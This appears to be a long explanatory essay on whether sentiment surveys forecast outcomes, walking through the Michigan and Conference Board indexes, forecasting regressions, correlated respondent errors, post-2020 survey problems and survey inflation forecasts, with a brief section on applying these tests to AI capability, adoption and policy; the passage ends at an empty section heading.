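# Do Surveys of Sentiment Forecast AI Progress?

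## What a sentiment measure is and how to test whether it forecasts

A sentiment measure is a single number that summarizes survey answers about how people feel about something, or whether they think it will get better or worse. The best-known examples come from economics. George Katona founded the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers in 1946. According to the university's *Survey Description*, its staff now interview about 1,000 people a month, and surveys in nineteen other places, including Austria and Taiwan, follow the same pattern.

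Pollsters now ask consumers, managers, programmers and the general public questions such as whether AI excites or worries them, whether it will help or harm, and whether their company plans to use more of it. Journalists often quote the results as hints about where AI is going, and they may be right to, but a measure can rise and fall along with an event without helping anyone predict it. Since the 1960s, economists have been trying to distinguish measures that help predict events from those that only move with them, and their method also applies to AI.

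### Four kinds of answer

Only some survey answers can turn out wrong. Michigan's interviewers ask whether now is a good or bad time to buy major household items. The answer is a feeling, which no later event can contradict. They also ask whether you and your family will be better off financially a year from now. The answer is an expectation that can be checked when the year is up, though "better off" is loose enough to leave room for argument. A forecast that prices will rise 3 percent over the next twelve months leaves much less room.

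An intention is a statement about the respondent's own conduct, such as "we will buy a car this year" or "our firm will start using AI in its call centre". Intentions can be poor forecasts. Fuhrer (1993) recounts in *What Role Does Consumer Sentiment Play in the U.S. Economy?* that the designers of Michigan's survey dropped its questions on spending plans after several studies found little correlation between what people planned to spend and what they spent.

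A dated probability, such as "there is a 30 percent chance that this will happen by the end of 2028", is the rarest kind of answer in opinion polls and the easiest to score. Its score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The 30 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. Over many forecasts, a lower average score is better.

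Headline indexes mix these kinds. According to the research synthesis *Consumer Confidence Measurement and Meaning*, Dominitz and Manski criticised confidence surveys in 2004 for their question types and answer categories. This matters for forecasting because respondents who must choose from "good times, bad times or uncertain" can't say how good or bad they expect times to be, or how sure they are.

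### From answers to an index

The Michigan Index of Consumer Sentiment rests on five questions:

1. Is your family better or worse off financially than a year ago?
2. Will it be better or worse off a year from now?
3. Will the country as a whole have good or bad times financially during the next twelve months?
4. Will the next five years or so bring continuous good times, or periods of widespread unemployment or depression?
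5. Is now a good or a bad time to buy major household items?

The University of Michigan's *Index Calculations* gives the formula for its Index of Consumer Sentiment. For each of five questions, the university calculates a balance score, the percentage of favourable answers minus the percentage of unfavourable ones. It adds 100 to each score to avoid negative numbers and rounds to a whole number. It then adds up the five results, divides by 6.7558 and adds 2.0. The divisor comes from the total for 1966, the base year, and scales that year's answers to 100. The 2.0 corrects for changes to the sample design dating from the 1950s.

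Suppose the five scores are 92, 112, 78, 84 and 94. Their sum is 460. Dividing by 6.7558 gives 68.1, and adding 2 gives an index of 70.1. If ten people in a sample of 1,000 switch from the pessimistic answer to the optimistic one on every question, each score rises by 2 and the sum by 10. The index then rises by about 1.5 points, so small monthly moves can come from very few people.

Business surveys use a closely related measure, the diffusion index. The best-known is the purchasing managers' index, or PMI, built from the answers of people who buy supplies for companies. S&P Global, a financial data company, asks about 600 American manufacturers whether output, new orders and so on are higher, lower or unchanged compared with the month before. The index for each item is the percentage answering "higher" plus half the percentage answering "unchanged" (S&P Global, *US Manufacturing PMI* (2025)).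 If 30 percent answer "higher", 60 percent "unchanged" and 10 percent "lower", the index is 30 + 30 = 60. A reading of 50 means that equal percentages answered "higher" and "lower". The headline number is a weighted average of five such indexes, with new orders counting for 30 percent and stocks of purchases for 10. The Institute for Supply Management, a professional body that publishes the main rival American PMI, weights its five equally (ISM (2026)).

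The two methods differ only in scale. In the example above, the balance score is 30 − 10 = 20, which becomes 120 under Michigan's method and 60 under the PMI method. In general, the diffusion index equals 50 plus half the balance score, so either can be calculated from the other. But the surveys ask different kinds of questions. A purchasing manager who reports that orders rose is relying on company records, while a householder who expects five years of good times is making a prediction.

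Both methods lose information. A month in which 60 percent are cheerful and 40 percent gloomy gets the same balance score as one in which 30 percent are cheerful, 10 percent gloomy and the rest indifferent. An index level is meaningful only relative to that index's own history. The Conference Board, a business research group with its own consumer confidence index, divides the favourable share by the sum of the favourable and unfavourable shares. In *Does Consumer Confidence Forecast Household Expenditure?*, Bram and Ludvigson (1998) applied the Michigan and Conference Board formulas to the same made-up answers. The same change in sentiment lowered the Michigan-style index by 7.3 points and the Conference Board-style index by 13.3.

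The neutral point of a survey doesn't have to coincide with zero growth in the thing surveyed. ISM's statisticians found by regression that its production index has to reach 52, not 50, before the Federal Reserve's measure of industrial production tends to grow, while an overall PMI of 47.5 is enough for the whole economy to expand. Forecasters therefore have to fit an index to the outcome before they can use it as a forecast.

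### The forecasting test

The test of a sentiment measure is whether adding it to a baseline, a forecast made without it, makes that forecast more accurate. The baseline may be as crude as "no change" or "the recent trend continues". The accuracy the measure adds is its forecasting information.

Economists usually test for this with a regression, a formula whose weights they choose so that it fits past data as closely as possible. With y for the outcome and S for the index, the standard version is:

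y(t) = a + b × [past values of y] + c × [other known data] + d₁S(t−1) + d₂S(t−2) + d₃S(t−3) + d₄S(t−4) + error

The baseline is the equation without the four S terms. In Bram and Ludvigson's version, y is the quarterly growth of consumer spending, and the baseline contains the previous four quarters of spending growth, labour income growth, changes in stock prices and changes in the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. They fitted it to 115 quarters, from 1968 to 1996, then added four quarters of a sentiment index and looked at what changed.

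One is the result of a joint test of whether d₁ to d₄ are all zero, in which case the index could be dropped without making the forecasts worse. Testing them one at a time can mislead. Neighbouring readings of an index resemble each other, so each of the four may look unimportant alone even when they matter as a group. The test yields a p-value, the probability of finding a group effect at least this large by chance if the index were useless.

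A low p-value shows only that an effect is unlikely to be luck, and even a tiny effect can have one. So researchers also report the gain in adjusted R². Plain R² is the share of the outcome's variation that the formula accounts for, and it never falls when you add a term, even a column of random numbers. Adjusted R² includes a penalty for each added term. It equals 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of observations and k is the number of terms. It can fall when a term is added, as it sometimes did when Bram and Ludvigson added an index.

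Both of these numbers measure how well the formula fits the data used to fit it. Forecasters have to predict data they don't yet have, so the out-of-sample test carries more weight. Bram and Ludvigson fitted their equations to data from 1968 to 1981 and used them to predict the first quarter of 1982. Then they added that quarter to the data, fitted the equations again, predicted the next quarter, and so on through late 1996. They did this with and without the index, and for each version took the square root of the average squared error. The score is the result with the index divided by the result without it. A score of 0.90 means the index cut the typical error by a tenth, and a score above 1 means the forecasts were better without it.

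This test often fails to detect a real difference, since fifteen years of quarterly data yield only 59 forecasts. Bram and Ludvigson doubted that the usual significance tests for it were very informative. A ratio of 0.97 in a short sample is therefore weak evidence either way.

The result also depends heavily on what the baseline includes. The economist Eric Leeper argued in 1992 that financial prices are available almost continuously and may already contain whatever households know. Adding these prices to the baseline can make a sentiment index look less informative. Data revisions are a less obvious problem. Official statisticians revise their figures, sometimes years later, whereas the Michigan and Conference Board indexes don't change after the final monthly release. A test that uses today's revised data therefore includes numbers in the baseline that nobody had when the forecast was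 due. To avoid this, Croushore (2004), in *Do Consumer Confidence Indexes Help Forecast Consumer Spending in Real Time?*, ran the test on the data available at the time.

### Correlation without information: an invented example

Suppose that a country's spending growth, measured from its long-run average, equals nine tenths of the previous quarter's growth plus an unpredictable surprise. The standard deviation of growth, its typical distance from that average, is 1 percentage point. A polling firm publishes a confidence index at the end of each quarter. Respondents know roughly how that quarter went and nothing more, so the index is 80, plus 10 for every percentage point of growth, plus random variation in mood with a standard deviation of 3.

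The correlation between this index and the next quarter's growth is 0.86. Plotted together, the two lines would look like proof that confidence drives spending. Here is how three forecasters would do over the long run:

| What the forecaster uses | Share of variation explained | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The index only | 74% | 0.51 |
| Last quarter's growth only | 81% | 0.44 |
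| Both | 81% | 0.44 |

The index adds nothing once you know that growth was 2 points above average. You would then expect an index of 100, and a reading of 103 reflects only an upward fluctuation in mood, which has no bearing on next quarter. In a real sample, the forecaster must also estimate the index's weight from limited data, so including the index would on average make the forecasts slightly worse.

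Real sentiment indexes can overlap heavily with economic data and still add some information. Fuhrer found that income, unemployment, inflation and interest rates account for roughly 70 percent of the variation in the Michigan index. When Barnes and Olivei (2013) forecast the next quarter's spending growth in *The Michigan Surveys of Consumers and Consumer Spending*, the index alone gave an adjusted R² of 0.230, economic data alone gave 0.385, and the two together gave 0.404.

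### How a measure can help

An index can beat a good baseline only if its respondents contribute information that the other data lack. They can do so in three ways.

Consumers may know things about their own lives that no statistic has picked up yet, such as that the boss has hinted at layoffs or that the family has decided to put off buying a car. Fuhrer quotes a newspaper's version of the argument, that consumers may not know the latest national output figure but do know that a neighbour has lost his job. Bram and Ludvigson found some support for this when they tested the survey questions separately. Those about jobs in the respondent's own area generally had the most predictive power, and the one asking whether the family was better off than a year ago had almost none. Wilcox (2008) suggests in *Consumer Sentiment and Consumer Spending* that households may also have a view on the effects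 of rare shocks, such as wars or oil embargoes, which a formula fitted to ordinary years cannot estimate.

The second way is speed. S&P Global collected the answers for its November 2025 PMI between 12 and 25 November and published the index on 1 December, well ahead of most official data for that month. Michigan publishes a preliminary reading in the middle of the month, based on about 420 interviews. According to a June 2026 Chicago Fed letter, economists follow consumer sentiment largely because it has held useful real-time information about spending, including for "nowcasting", which means estimating current conditions before the official figures are available. Once the official figure is published, an index whose only advantage was speed adds no further information, so a test that uses the full data will find no predictive value in it, even though it was useful when it came out.

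Finally, the mood itself may change the outcome, which has always been Michigan's own case for its survey. When many people turn pessimistic together, they postpone large purchases and sales fall, as they feared. This effect is hard to separate from the first, because people may be gloomy for good reasons. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two with data from individual American states, and concluded that the link between confidence and later activity is mostly due to news about the future. Shifts in mood with no news behind them, which economists call "animal spirits", played a smaller part, though with the Great Recession in the sample that part was somewhat larger than earlier work had suggested. Events in 1991 also count against a strong version of the theory. Some observers had blamed the recession on a collapse of confidence, but after confidence rebounded sharply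 in the first half of the year, output grew by only 0.9 percent in the second half, as Fuhrer points out.

### Why a thousand answers can be worth four

Survey respondents' errors are usually not independent, because the respondents read the same news. This weakens the wisdom-of-crowds argument that people often give for trusting surveys. If the errors were independent, those in opposite directions would cancel, and the average of a thousand guesses should be very good even if some of the guesses were wild.

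Suppose that N people each estimate some quantity. One person's error has standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of the average, the square of its standard error, is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by N². There are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r × s², which gives:

variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

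Only the second term in the bracket shrinks as N grows. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same formula to panels of judges and concludes that adding judges cannot push the bracket below r.

Let respondents guess what percentage of companies will use some technology in two years' time, and let a typical guess be off by 20 percentage points. The standard error of the average then comes out as follows:

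| Respondents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

If their errors are independent, 1,000 people can estimate the answer to within about 0.6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, they are off by about 10 points, and adding another 99,000 people makes no visible difference. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) treats a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Arbuzov's formula for that number is N/(1 + (N − 1)r), which gives four people for 1,000 respondents and r = 0.25. Even r = 0.01, which few pollsters would notice, reduces the 1,000 to about 91. A poll's published margin of error normally covers only the chance involved in picking the sample, not shared error.

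Correlation also grows when people can see each other's answers. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which seeing other members' predictions made people's predictions more alike and could make the group less accurate. Opinions about AI form in somewhat similar conditions, since it is in the news every day.

Shared error can also last a long time. Souleles (2001), in *Consumer Sentiment*, examined the individual household answers behind the Michigan index and found that forecast errors did not average out even over almost twenty years. Households underestimated how far inflation would fall in the early 1980s and again in the 1990s.

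An error that respondents share harms a forecast only if it changes over time. If respondents are always 10 points too gloomy, the regression absorbs the gap in its constant term and the index forecasts just as well. But if alarming headlines push everyone's answers the same way and no real change follows, the index becomes less reliable. A forecaster looking at the index alone cannot tell such a shift from one caused by real news.

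### Three outcomes for AI

A sentiment measure can improve forecasts of one outcome and worsen forecasts of another, even within economics. In Bram and Ludvigson's out-of-sample test for 1982 to 1996, the Conference Board index reduced the forecast error for total spending and cars but increased it for services. People's answers about AI might help forecast at least three different things, and each needs its own baseline.

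AI capability means what AI systems can do, which researchers measure by benchmarks and completed tasks. The general public is poorly placed to forecast it. Consumers' plans do not determine what the next model can do, and developers usually publish test scores with a new model, so a survey does not provide earlier information. Public sentiment could affect capability only indirectly, through investment. Any information that helps forecast capability probably comes from people close to the research, and a survey should be tested on whether it forecasts better than the recent trend in benchmark scores.

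There is more reason to hope that surveys can forecast AI adoption, meaning how many people or firms use AI and how much, because the respondents are the adopters. They know their plans, or think they do, and official statistics on usage arrive late. But Michigan's experience with spending plans is a warning, and since usage has been growing, a forecast that recent growth will continue is hard to beat.

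Sentiment can affect policy more directly than it affects other outcomes, because respondents vote and politicians read polls. But the standard regression is hardest to use for policy, because laws are few, they either pass or fail, and a baseline forecast of "no new law this year" is often right.

All three have short records. Bram and Ludvigson had 115 quarters of data to estimate about twenty weights, and most surveys about AI have run for only a few years. In most cases the regression has to be replaced by a plainer test, which checks whether respondents' predictions or a simple extrapolation from the same date came closer to what happened.

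## Consumer sentiment and household spending

The argument over whether consumer sentiment can forecast household spending began soon after the first surveys, in the 1940s, and the recession of 1990–91 revived it. Households account for about two thirds of American spending on output, so even a small improvement in the forecast would be useful.

### Fourteen percent, then three

The best-known test, *Does Consumer Sentiment Forecast Household Spending?* (Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox, 1994), came out of the debate over the 1990–91 recession. It regressed growth in inflation-adjusted consumer spending on the previous four quarters of the Michigan index. The index alone explained about 14 percent of the variation in the next quarter's growth. With other predictors included, chiefly past growth in spending and in labour income, the index added only about 3 percentage points. Garrett, Hernández-Murillo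 and Owyang (2003) report both figures in *Does Consumer Sentiment Predict Regional Consumption?*.

Later writers describe this result in ways that sound contradictory. Economists at the Kansas City Fed cite the 1994 paper as showing that the Michigan index adds little to a forecast. Nicholas Souleles, in *Consumer Sentiment*, cites it as showing that the index contains information that aggregate income does not. Both descriptions fit a gain of 3 percentage points in explained variation. The gain was too regular to be luck, but it would not help a forecaster much. If the baseline explains 40 percent of the variation, raising that to 43 percent cuts the typical error by about 2.5 percent, so a forecaster whose typical error was 0.50 points would now be off by 0.49.

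Garrett and colleagues tested whether the link between sentiment and spending also held in individual states. Nobody published retail sales by state, so they calculated them by dividing each state's sales tax receipts by its tax rate, for 43 states and the District of Columbia, from 1973 to 2002. After accounting for past sales and income, they found that the Michigan index had a statistically significant link with later sales growth in 19 of the 44 places. In those 19, it explained another 4.6 percent of the variation on average. When they removed states from the national total one at a time, starting with those where the index worked best, the national link lost significance after six. They concluded that the index had limited practical value at best for state forecasts.

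### The Conference Board's lead

Carroll and his co-authors had looked only at the Michigan index. Bram and Ludvigson compared it with the Conference Board's and added stock prices and interest rates to the baseline. In the 1997 draft of their study, each index alone explained about 15 percent of the variation in the next quarter's growth in total spending, while the baseline without any survey explained about 40 percent. Once they had included the baseline and allowed separately for the 1990–91 recession, the Michigan index added nothing, the Conference Board index added 9 percentage points, and the Conference Board's expectations questions alone added 12. A gain of 9 points on a baseline of 40 percent cuts the typical error by about 8 percent, which a forecaster would notice.

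The wording of the questions may explain the gap. The Conference Board asks about change: whether business conditions, jobs and family income will be better or worse in six months. Two of Michigan's three forward-looking questions ask whether times will be good or bad, which is mostly a question about a level. Growth in spending is a change, so answers about change ought to follow it more closely. Bram and Ludvigson suggested this explanation but did not test it.

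The 1990–91 recession affected the Michigan index's results more than its rival's. The Michigan index added 11 points to the forecast of spending on cars with the recession in the sample, but only 2 once the recession was accounted for. Much of the evidence that the index was useful therefore came from a single episode, in which confidence swung sharply around the Gulf War.

The Conference Board's lead has not held up especially well either. Kansas City Fed economists point out that its advantage in Bram and Ludvigson's test came mostly from the 1980s and had shrunk by 1996, when the data end. Garrett and colleagues still found it ahead in national retail sales up to 2002, where it added 4.7 points, compared with Michigan's 1.9. *Consumer Confidence and Consumer Spending* (Ludvigson 2004) reviewed the evidence and concluded, as most later writers have, that the surveys contain some information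 about future spending, but that other economic and financial indicators contain much of it too, and the rest explains only a modest amount.

### Biased households, useful answers

A national average can't show which households were wrong, or for how long. Souleles had individual answers to the Michigan survey from December 1978 to June 1996, and could check some of them because the survey interviews some households twice. A household that expected to be better off in a year could report a year later whether it was.

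The persistent errors in these forecasts varied with inflation and the business cycle. People generally underestimated how severe the cycle would be. Their errors also differed by group. During the expansions late in the sample, high-income households did better than they had expected and low-income households did somewhat worse.

Rational people can also look biased if they are observed for only a few years, since nobody can foresee an oil shock. Souleles thinks five years may well be too short for such errors to average out. Even twenty might be, so he calls the expectations biased "at least ex post", meaning in hindsight. Whether the households were irrational or unlucky matters less to a forecaster, because anyone who had taken their answers at face value would have been wrong in the same direction for a long time.

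Answers to the Michigan survey still helped to forecast spending. Souleles matched households in the survey with similar households in a government survey of expenditure, and tested whether the more confident kinds of household later changed their spending differently from the less confident kinds. Comparing households at the same date, when all of them faced the same stock market, rules out the usual objection that the index only reflects earlier moves in the market.

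The finding is hard to reconcile with the permanent income hypothesis, a standard theory in which people set today's spending based on everything they expect to earn. Under that theory, a household that has become more confident has already raised its spending, so its confidence shouldn't predict further changes. The direction of the effect also seems to differ between national and household data. In the national data of Carroll and his co-authors, high confidence came before faster growth in spending. In the household data, confident people saved less, as you would expect if worried people put money aside for emergencies, and people who save less now have less room to increase their spending later. Carroll and his co-authors suggested that habit makes people slow to act on good news, which could explain the national pattern but doesn't obviously explain the household one.

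### News or mood

Economists who accept that sentiment has a little predictive power disagree about whether it only reflects information about the economy or also affects the economy itself. Robert Hall and Olivier Blanchard both argued in 1993 that an unexplained shift in consumers' behaviour had helped cause the 1990–91 recession, and Blanchard attributed the shift to long-lasting pessimism. In some theoretical models, a change of mood can have such an effect. If each firm hires only when it expects other firms to hire, optimism and pessimism can both prove correct, and a change of mood is enough to move the economy between high and low hiring.

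The two accounts imply different patterns over time. Unfounded optimism should raise spending temporarily, while real news of better times should raise it permanently, because the better times arrive. To distinguish the two accounts, Barsky and Sims (2012), in *Information, Animal Spirits, and the Meaning of Innovations in Consumer Confidence*, traced how the economy responded to changes in confidence that earlier data could not account for. They compared these responses with those a theoretical model produces under each account. In the 2009 version of the paper, they found little evidence that mood has a strong effect of its own. The unexplained changes in confidence looked more like a noisy measure of changes in how fast people expect productivity to grow over a fairly long period.

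Bram and Ludvigson ran a comparable test in their draft, with less clear results. After a surprise rise in the Michigan index, total spending was still about 0.5 percent higher ten quarters later, which suggests the rise reflected news. After a surprise rise in the Conference Board index, the effect died out in about three quarters, which looks more like mood, or like news about only the next few months. The results of such studies also depend on the years they cover, as Choi and colleagues found when they included the Great Recession.

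Survey answers can contain news about productivity even if households misjudge their own finances for years, because Barsky and Sims's result concerns surprise changes in the average answer. Households that are always too pessimistic can still become less so when the outlook for productivity improves. The result also suggests that the usual test slightly understates the predictive value of sentiment, since it scores forecasts of the next quarter and the news may concern the next several years.

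The dispute affects how forecasters should interpret a fall in sentiment. If moods cause spending, a fall is a warning even when nothing else looks wrong. But if sentiment matters only because it reflects news, a fall caused by politics or a change in the questionnaire is not a warning. Forecasters have had to deal with both kinds of fall since 2020.

### The break after 2020

Consumer sentiment and spending moved together more closely before 2020 than they do now. The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) tracks the correlation between each sentiment index and annual growth in real spending over rolling ten-year windows. Before 2020 the correlation averaged 0.69 for the Michigan index and 0.60 for the Conference Board's. It had already begun to slip before the pandemic, then fell sharply, and is now about zero for Michigan and about 0.35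 for the Conference Board. The method accounts for part of the drop, because the large swings of 2020 stay inside a ten-year window until 2030. But the gap between sentiment and spending has lasted for years after the pandemic.

The loss of that correlation matters less if the index never added much to the forecast, as the next test suggests. In May 2025 sentiment was falling and spending was steady. In *Forecasting with Feelings*, José Mustre-del-Río and Jalen Nichols of the Kansas City Fed built a baseline forecast from growth in spending and labour income in the current and previous three quarters. They fitted it to data from 1967 to 2019 so that the pandemic would not distort the weights. Then they made six versions that added sentiment, using the Michigan index, the Conference Board index or both, with either the full indexes or only their expectations questions. They averaged the six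 forecasts and compared the result with the baseline.

Over thirty years, forecasts with and without sentiment were almost identical. For the next two quarters of 2025 they differed by less than half a percentage point, which is small relative to the models' past errors. Mustre-del-Río and Nichols measure growth over a full year, which favours the baseline at short horizons. Three of the four quarters in a forecast for next quarter have already happened, so a survey can add little. The baseline loses this advantage four quarters ahead, but the forecasts were still alike. The baseline also left out stock prices and interest rates, which had reduced the Michigan index's predictive value in earlier tests. That made it easier to improve on than the 1998 baseline, but sentiment still made hardly any difference. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told reporters the same month that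 "the link between sentiment data and consumer spending has been weak".

The Michigan survey also moved from telephone to web interviews, beginning in April 2024. Respondents became less optimistic, presumably because people give more positive answers when speaking to an interviewer. Cummings and Tedeschi estimated in 2024 that the switch had lowered the index by about 9 points. The Conference Board had moved its survey from mail to web in 2021 with little effect.

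The Chicago Fed puts the current error in the Michigan index at 25 to 30 points, much larger than just after the switch online. Its economists compared the index with the Conference Board's, with commercial polls by Morning Consult and Rasmussen, and with two daily measures taken from news and social media. They counted any lasting drift that appeared only in the Michigan index as error. This assumes that the other measures are right, and in practice that Morning Consult's poll is, because it accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the corrected index. The 25 to 30 points are therefore roughly the gap between two surveys that ask the same questions. Since Morning Consult also polls online, the move online can't be the whole explanation. The economists suspect that the new method and the survey's choice of topics affect each other, but they can't determine how from their model.

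Whatever the cause, the error's growth harms forecasts more than its size does. In a forecasting equation, a bias that grows from about 10 points to 25 or more in two years looks like a collapse in confidence.

### Partisan answers

Claudia Sahm, an economist who once forecast consumer spending at the Federal Reserve, described another problem in Stay-At-Home Macro's 2026 article *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It*. Over three months that spring, Republicans' average sentiment was 55 index points above Democrats', while the gap between the top and bottom thirds of households by income was only 13 points. The partisan gap had been under 20 points in spring 2008. Republicans and Democrats trade places when the White House changes hands, which has little to do with household finances.

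The two shifts would largely cancel if the parties were always equally represented, but the survey's sampling does not account for party, and the move to the web happened to bring in fewer Republicans and more Democrats. With a gap of 55 points, replacing one Republican in every hundred respondents with a Democrat lowers the index by about half a point. Sahm calculates that the index would have been 7 points higher in spring 2026 if the party shares had stayed as they were in early 2024. That figure probably overlaps with Cummings and Tedeschi's 9 points, because the party mix changed when the method did, so the two should not be added.

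In Sahm's data, sentiment fell among both Republicans and Democrats in early 2026, as petrol prices rose almost 50 percent from their late-February level. It also fell in both groups at the start of the pandemic and during the inflation of 2021–22. This pattern does not support Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who has dismissed the Michigan index as a survey of how Democrats feel. Sahm advises following changes within each party and distrusting the overall level.

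Survey results from the months after the November 2026 midterm elections, which the Democrats won, support the second half of that advice. Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026) reports that the index rose from 51.5 to 55.7, while economists had predicted 53.0. The survey's director, Joanne Hsu, said that expectations had improved but people's view of their current finances had slipped slightly. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn, reports that Republicans' expectations had moved in the opposite direction from those of Democrats and independents since the vote, though all were describing the same economy.

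### A forecast for October 2026

The Chicago Fed's economists published a dated forecast that readers could check, which is unusual in this literature. They used data up to April 2026 to forecast real consumer spending growth over the twelve months to October. Their equation included past growth in spending and disposable income, share prices, the ten-year government bond yield, and a sentiment index. It gave 1.3 percent with the published Michigan index and 2.0 percent with their corrected index. Spending had grown 2.1 percent over the twelve months to April.

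Real consumer spending in October was 2.5 percent higher than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Real Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), the St. Louis Fed's copy of the official series. The figure came out on 25 November.

| Forecast of growth in the year to October 2026 | Predicted | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equation with the Michigan index | 1.3% | 1.2 too low |
| Equation with the Chicago Fed's corrected index | 2.0% | 0.5 too low |
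| No change from April | 2.1% | 0.4 too low |

The corrected index was much more accurate than the original, and assuming no change was slightly more accurate than either. Half of the twelve months had already passed when the Chicago Fed made its forecasts, which makes an error of 1.2 points look worse. But this is only one forecast, a difference of 0.1 points is too small to be meaningful, and the government may still revise the October figure.

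The Chicago Fed's longer test had similar results. Its economists repeated the exercise month by month with the data forecasters had at the time, and looked at the errors since April 2022. For most of that period, adding either index made the equation less accurate. The gap has been narrowing, and since late 2025 the equation with the corrected index has been slightly more accurate than the one without sentiment. The economists won't say whether that will last.

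Over the same months the Michigan index fell to record lows, with the lowest, 44.8, in May 2026. During the Great Recession it had ranged from the low 50s to the low 60s. FRED data show that real spending, at an annual rate, was $355 billion higher than a year earlier in April and $435 billion higher in May. June's gain was about the same as May's, at 2.7 percent. The index stood at 46.3 in early October, down from 53.6 a year before, according to the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026). The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

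Adding back Sahm's 7 points would raise the May reading to about 52, which would not be a record low but would still be typical of a recession. Prices may explain some of the remaining pessimism. They rose 3.8 percent in the year to October, and households can be angry about higher prices and still pay them. Spending might have grown faster if people had felt better. But a forecaster who cut the spending forecast in May because of the record low would have been wrong for at least the next five months.

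### Turning points and speed

Sahm defends the survey because, as a forecaster, she found it a useful addition to her other data, particularly around turning points, when the economy goes from growth to recession or back. She also cites Alex Bryson and David Blanchflower, who found that the Michigan index has reliably predicted American recessions and that similar measures are informative in other countries. The tests could miss this benefit because an equation fitted to thirty years of quarters mostly reflects ordinary ones, in which next quarter looks much like this one and a survey adds nothing. If sentiment is useful only three or four times in that period, its average improvement to forecasts will be close to zero.

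*The Usefulness of Consumer Confidence Indexes in the United States*, a Bank of Canada study, uses an equation for spending in which confidence counts only when it moves by a large amount. It concludes that forecasters should pay attention to confidence mainly when economic or political uncertainty is high.

There are few turning points on which to test whether sentiment helps to predict them. Michigan's good record in Bram and Ludvigson's data depended heavily on 1990–91, which may count as a turning point predicted but is only one observation. Other researchers found that the Conference Board index would have helped to predict the same recession, but they could not extend the result to other years. There have also been false alarms. Garrett and colleagues note that confidence fell by about a fifth between the attacks of 11 September 2001 and March 2003, while real spending grew 4.9 percent,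 more slowly than before but without a slump. The spring of 2026 brought the conditions under which defenders expect sentiment to predict a downturn, with a war, a jump in petrol prices, and a large fall in sentiment among supporters of both parties, but spending had not turned down by October.

The case for sentiment surveys is stronger on speed. Michigan's final reading for October was due on 23 October, while BEA published that month's spending on 25 November, in *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). The early October survey had shown a 12 percent drop in the index of current conditions, and Hsu reported that people's view of whether it was a good time to buy large household goods had plummeted. Real spending fell by less than 0.1 percent on the month, and Xinhua notes that growth before inflation was slightly below economists' forecasts. The survey got the direction right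 a month or more early, but nobody could have guessed from a 12 percent drop that spending would barely change.

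## Survey expectations of inflation and of stock returns

The Michigan survey also includes a question with a much better forecasting record than its sentiment index. Interviewers ask by what percentage prices will go up or down over the next twelve months, so the median answer is a numerical forecast for a set date. Survey forecasts of inflation have often beaten economists' models. Other surveys ask investors a similar question about the return they expect from shares, but investors have tended to expect high returns when low ones were more likely.

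### Three surveys and 29 models

*Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2005; journal version 2007) compared 38 ways of forecasting American inflation a year ahead. It is still the standard evidence that surveys can forecast.

Nine of the 38 forecasting methods used surveys. The Livingston survey polls economists in business, government and universities every June and December. The Survey of Professional Forecasters polls professionals, most of them in business, once a quarter. The Michigan survey polls households. Ang and colleagues used each survey's median forecast unadjusted and in two versions corrected for past bias.

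The other 29 were statistical models. Four used only past inflation. Ten added measures of economic activity, following the Phillips curve, the theory that prices rise faster when the economy runs near capacity. Fifteen used interest rates, since lenders who expect inflation demand higher rates. The baseline was ARMA(1,1), a formula that predicts the next quarter's inflation from the latest quarter's inflation and its latest forecast error.

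The out-of-sample test followed the same design as Bram and Ludvigson's. It ran from late 1985 to the end of 2002, and each forecast covered the following year. The table gives each method's typical error divided by the baseline's, so lower is better.

| Method | Consumer prices | Excluding food and energy | Spending deflator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
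| Livingston survey | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| Michigan households | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| Best Phillips curve model | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Best interest rate model | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

For consumer price inflation, the baseline's typical error was 1.14 percentage points. The professionals' was about 0.89, or 22 percent lower. In the spending tests, the largest reduction from a sentiment index was about 8 percent. Even the households, who were not chosen for their knowledge of economics, forecast inflation better than every model in the table.

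The surveys did badly at forecasting outcomes that respondents hadn't been asked about. One was the spending deflator, a different price index that the government calculates from what households buy. Households also did badly at forecasting prices excluding food and energy, which is understandable because groceries and petrol are the prices they see most often.

The comparison slightly favoured the models. Respondents had to answer before the latest figures were out, while some of the models used data that statisticians had revised later. The "best" model in each row was also chosen in hindsight, and a forecaster in 1985 could not have known which it would be. That hindsight matters for the one model that beat the surveys, which switches between a high-inflation and a low-inflation pattern. From 1995 on, its ratio for consumer prices was 0.76, against 0.79 for the Livingston survey, but over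 the longer period its ratio was 1.25. When Ang and colleagues used a regression to set weights from past performance, the professionals got about 0.8 and the switching model almost nothing.

Correcting the forecasts for bias mostly made them worse. Correcting the Livingston forecast raised its ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The corrections are estimated from past data, and the errors people made in the 1970s were probably a poor guide to the ones they would make in the 1990s, even though Souleles found household errors that lasted almost twenty years.

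### Why the surveys might win

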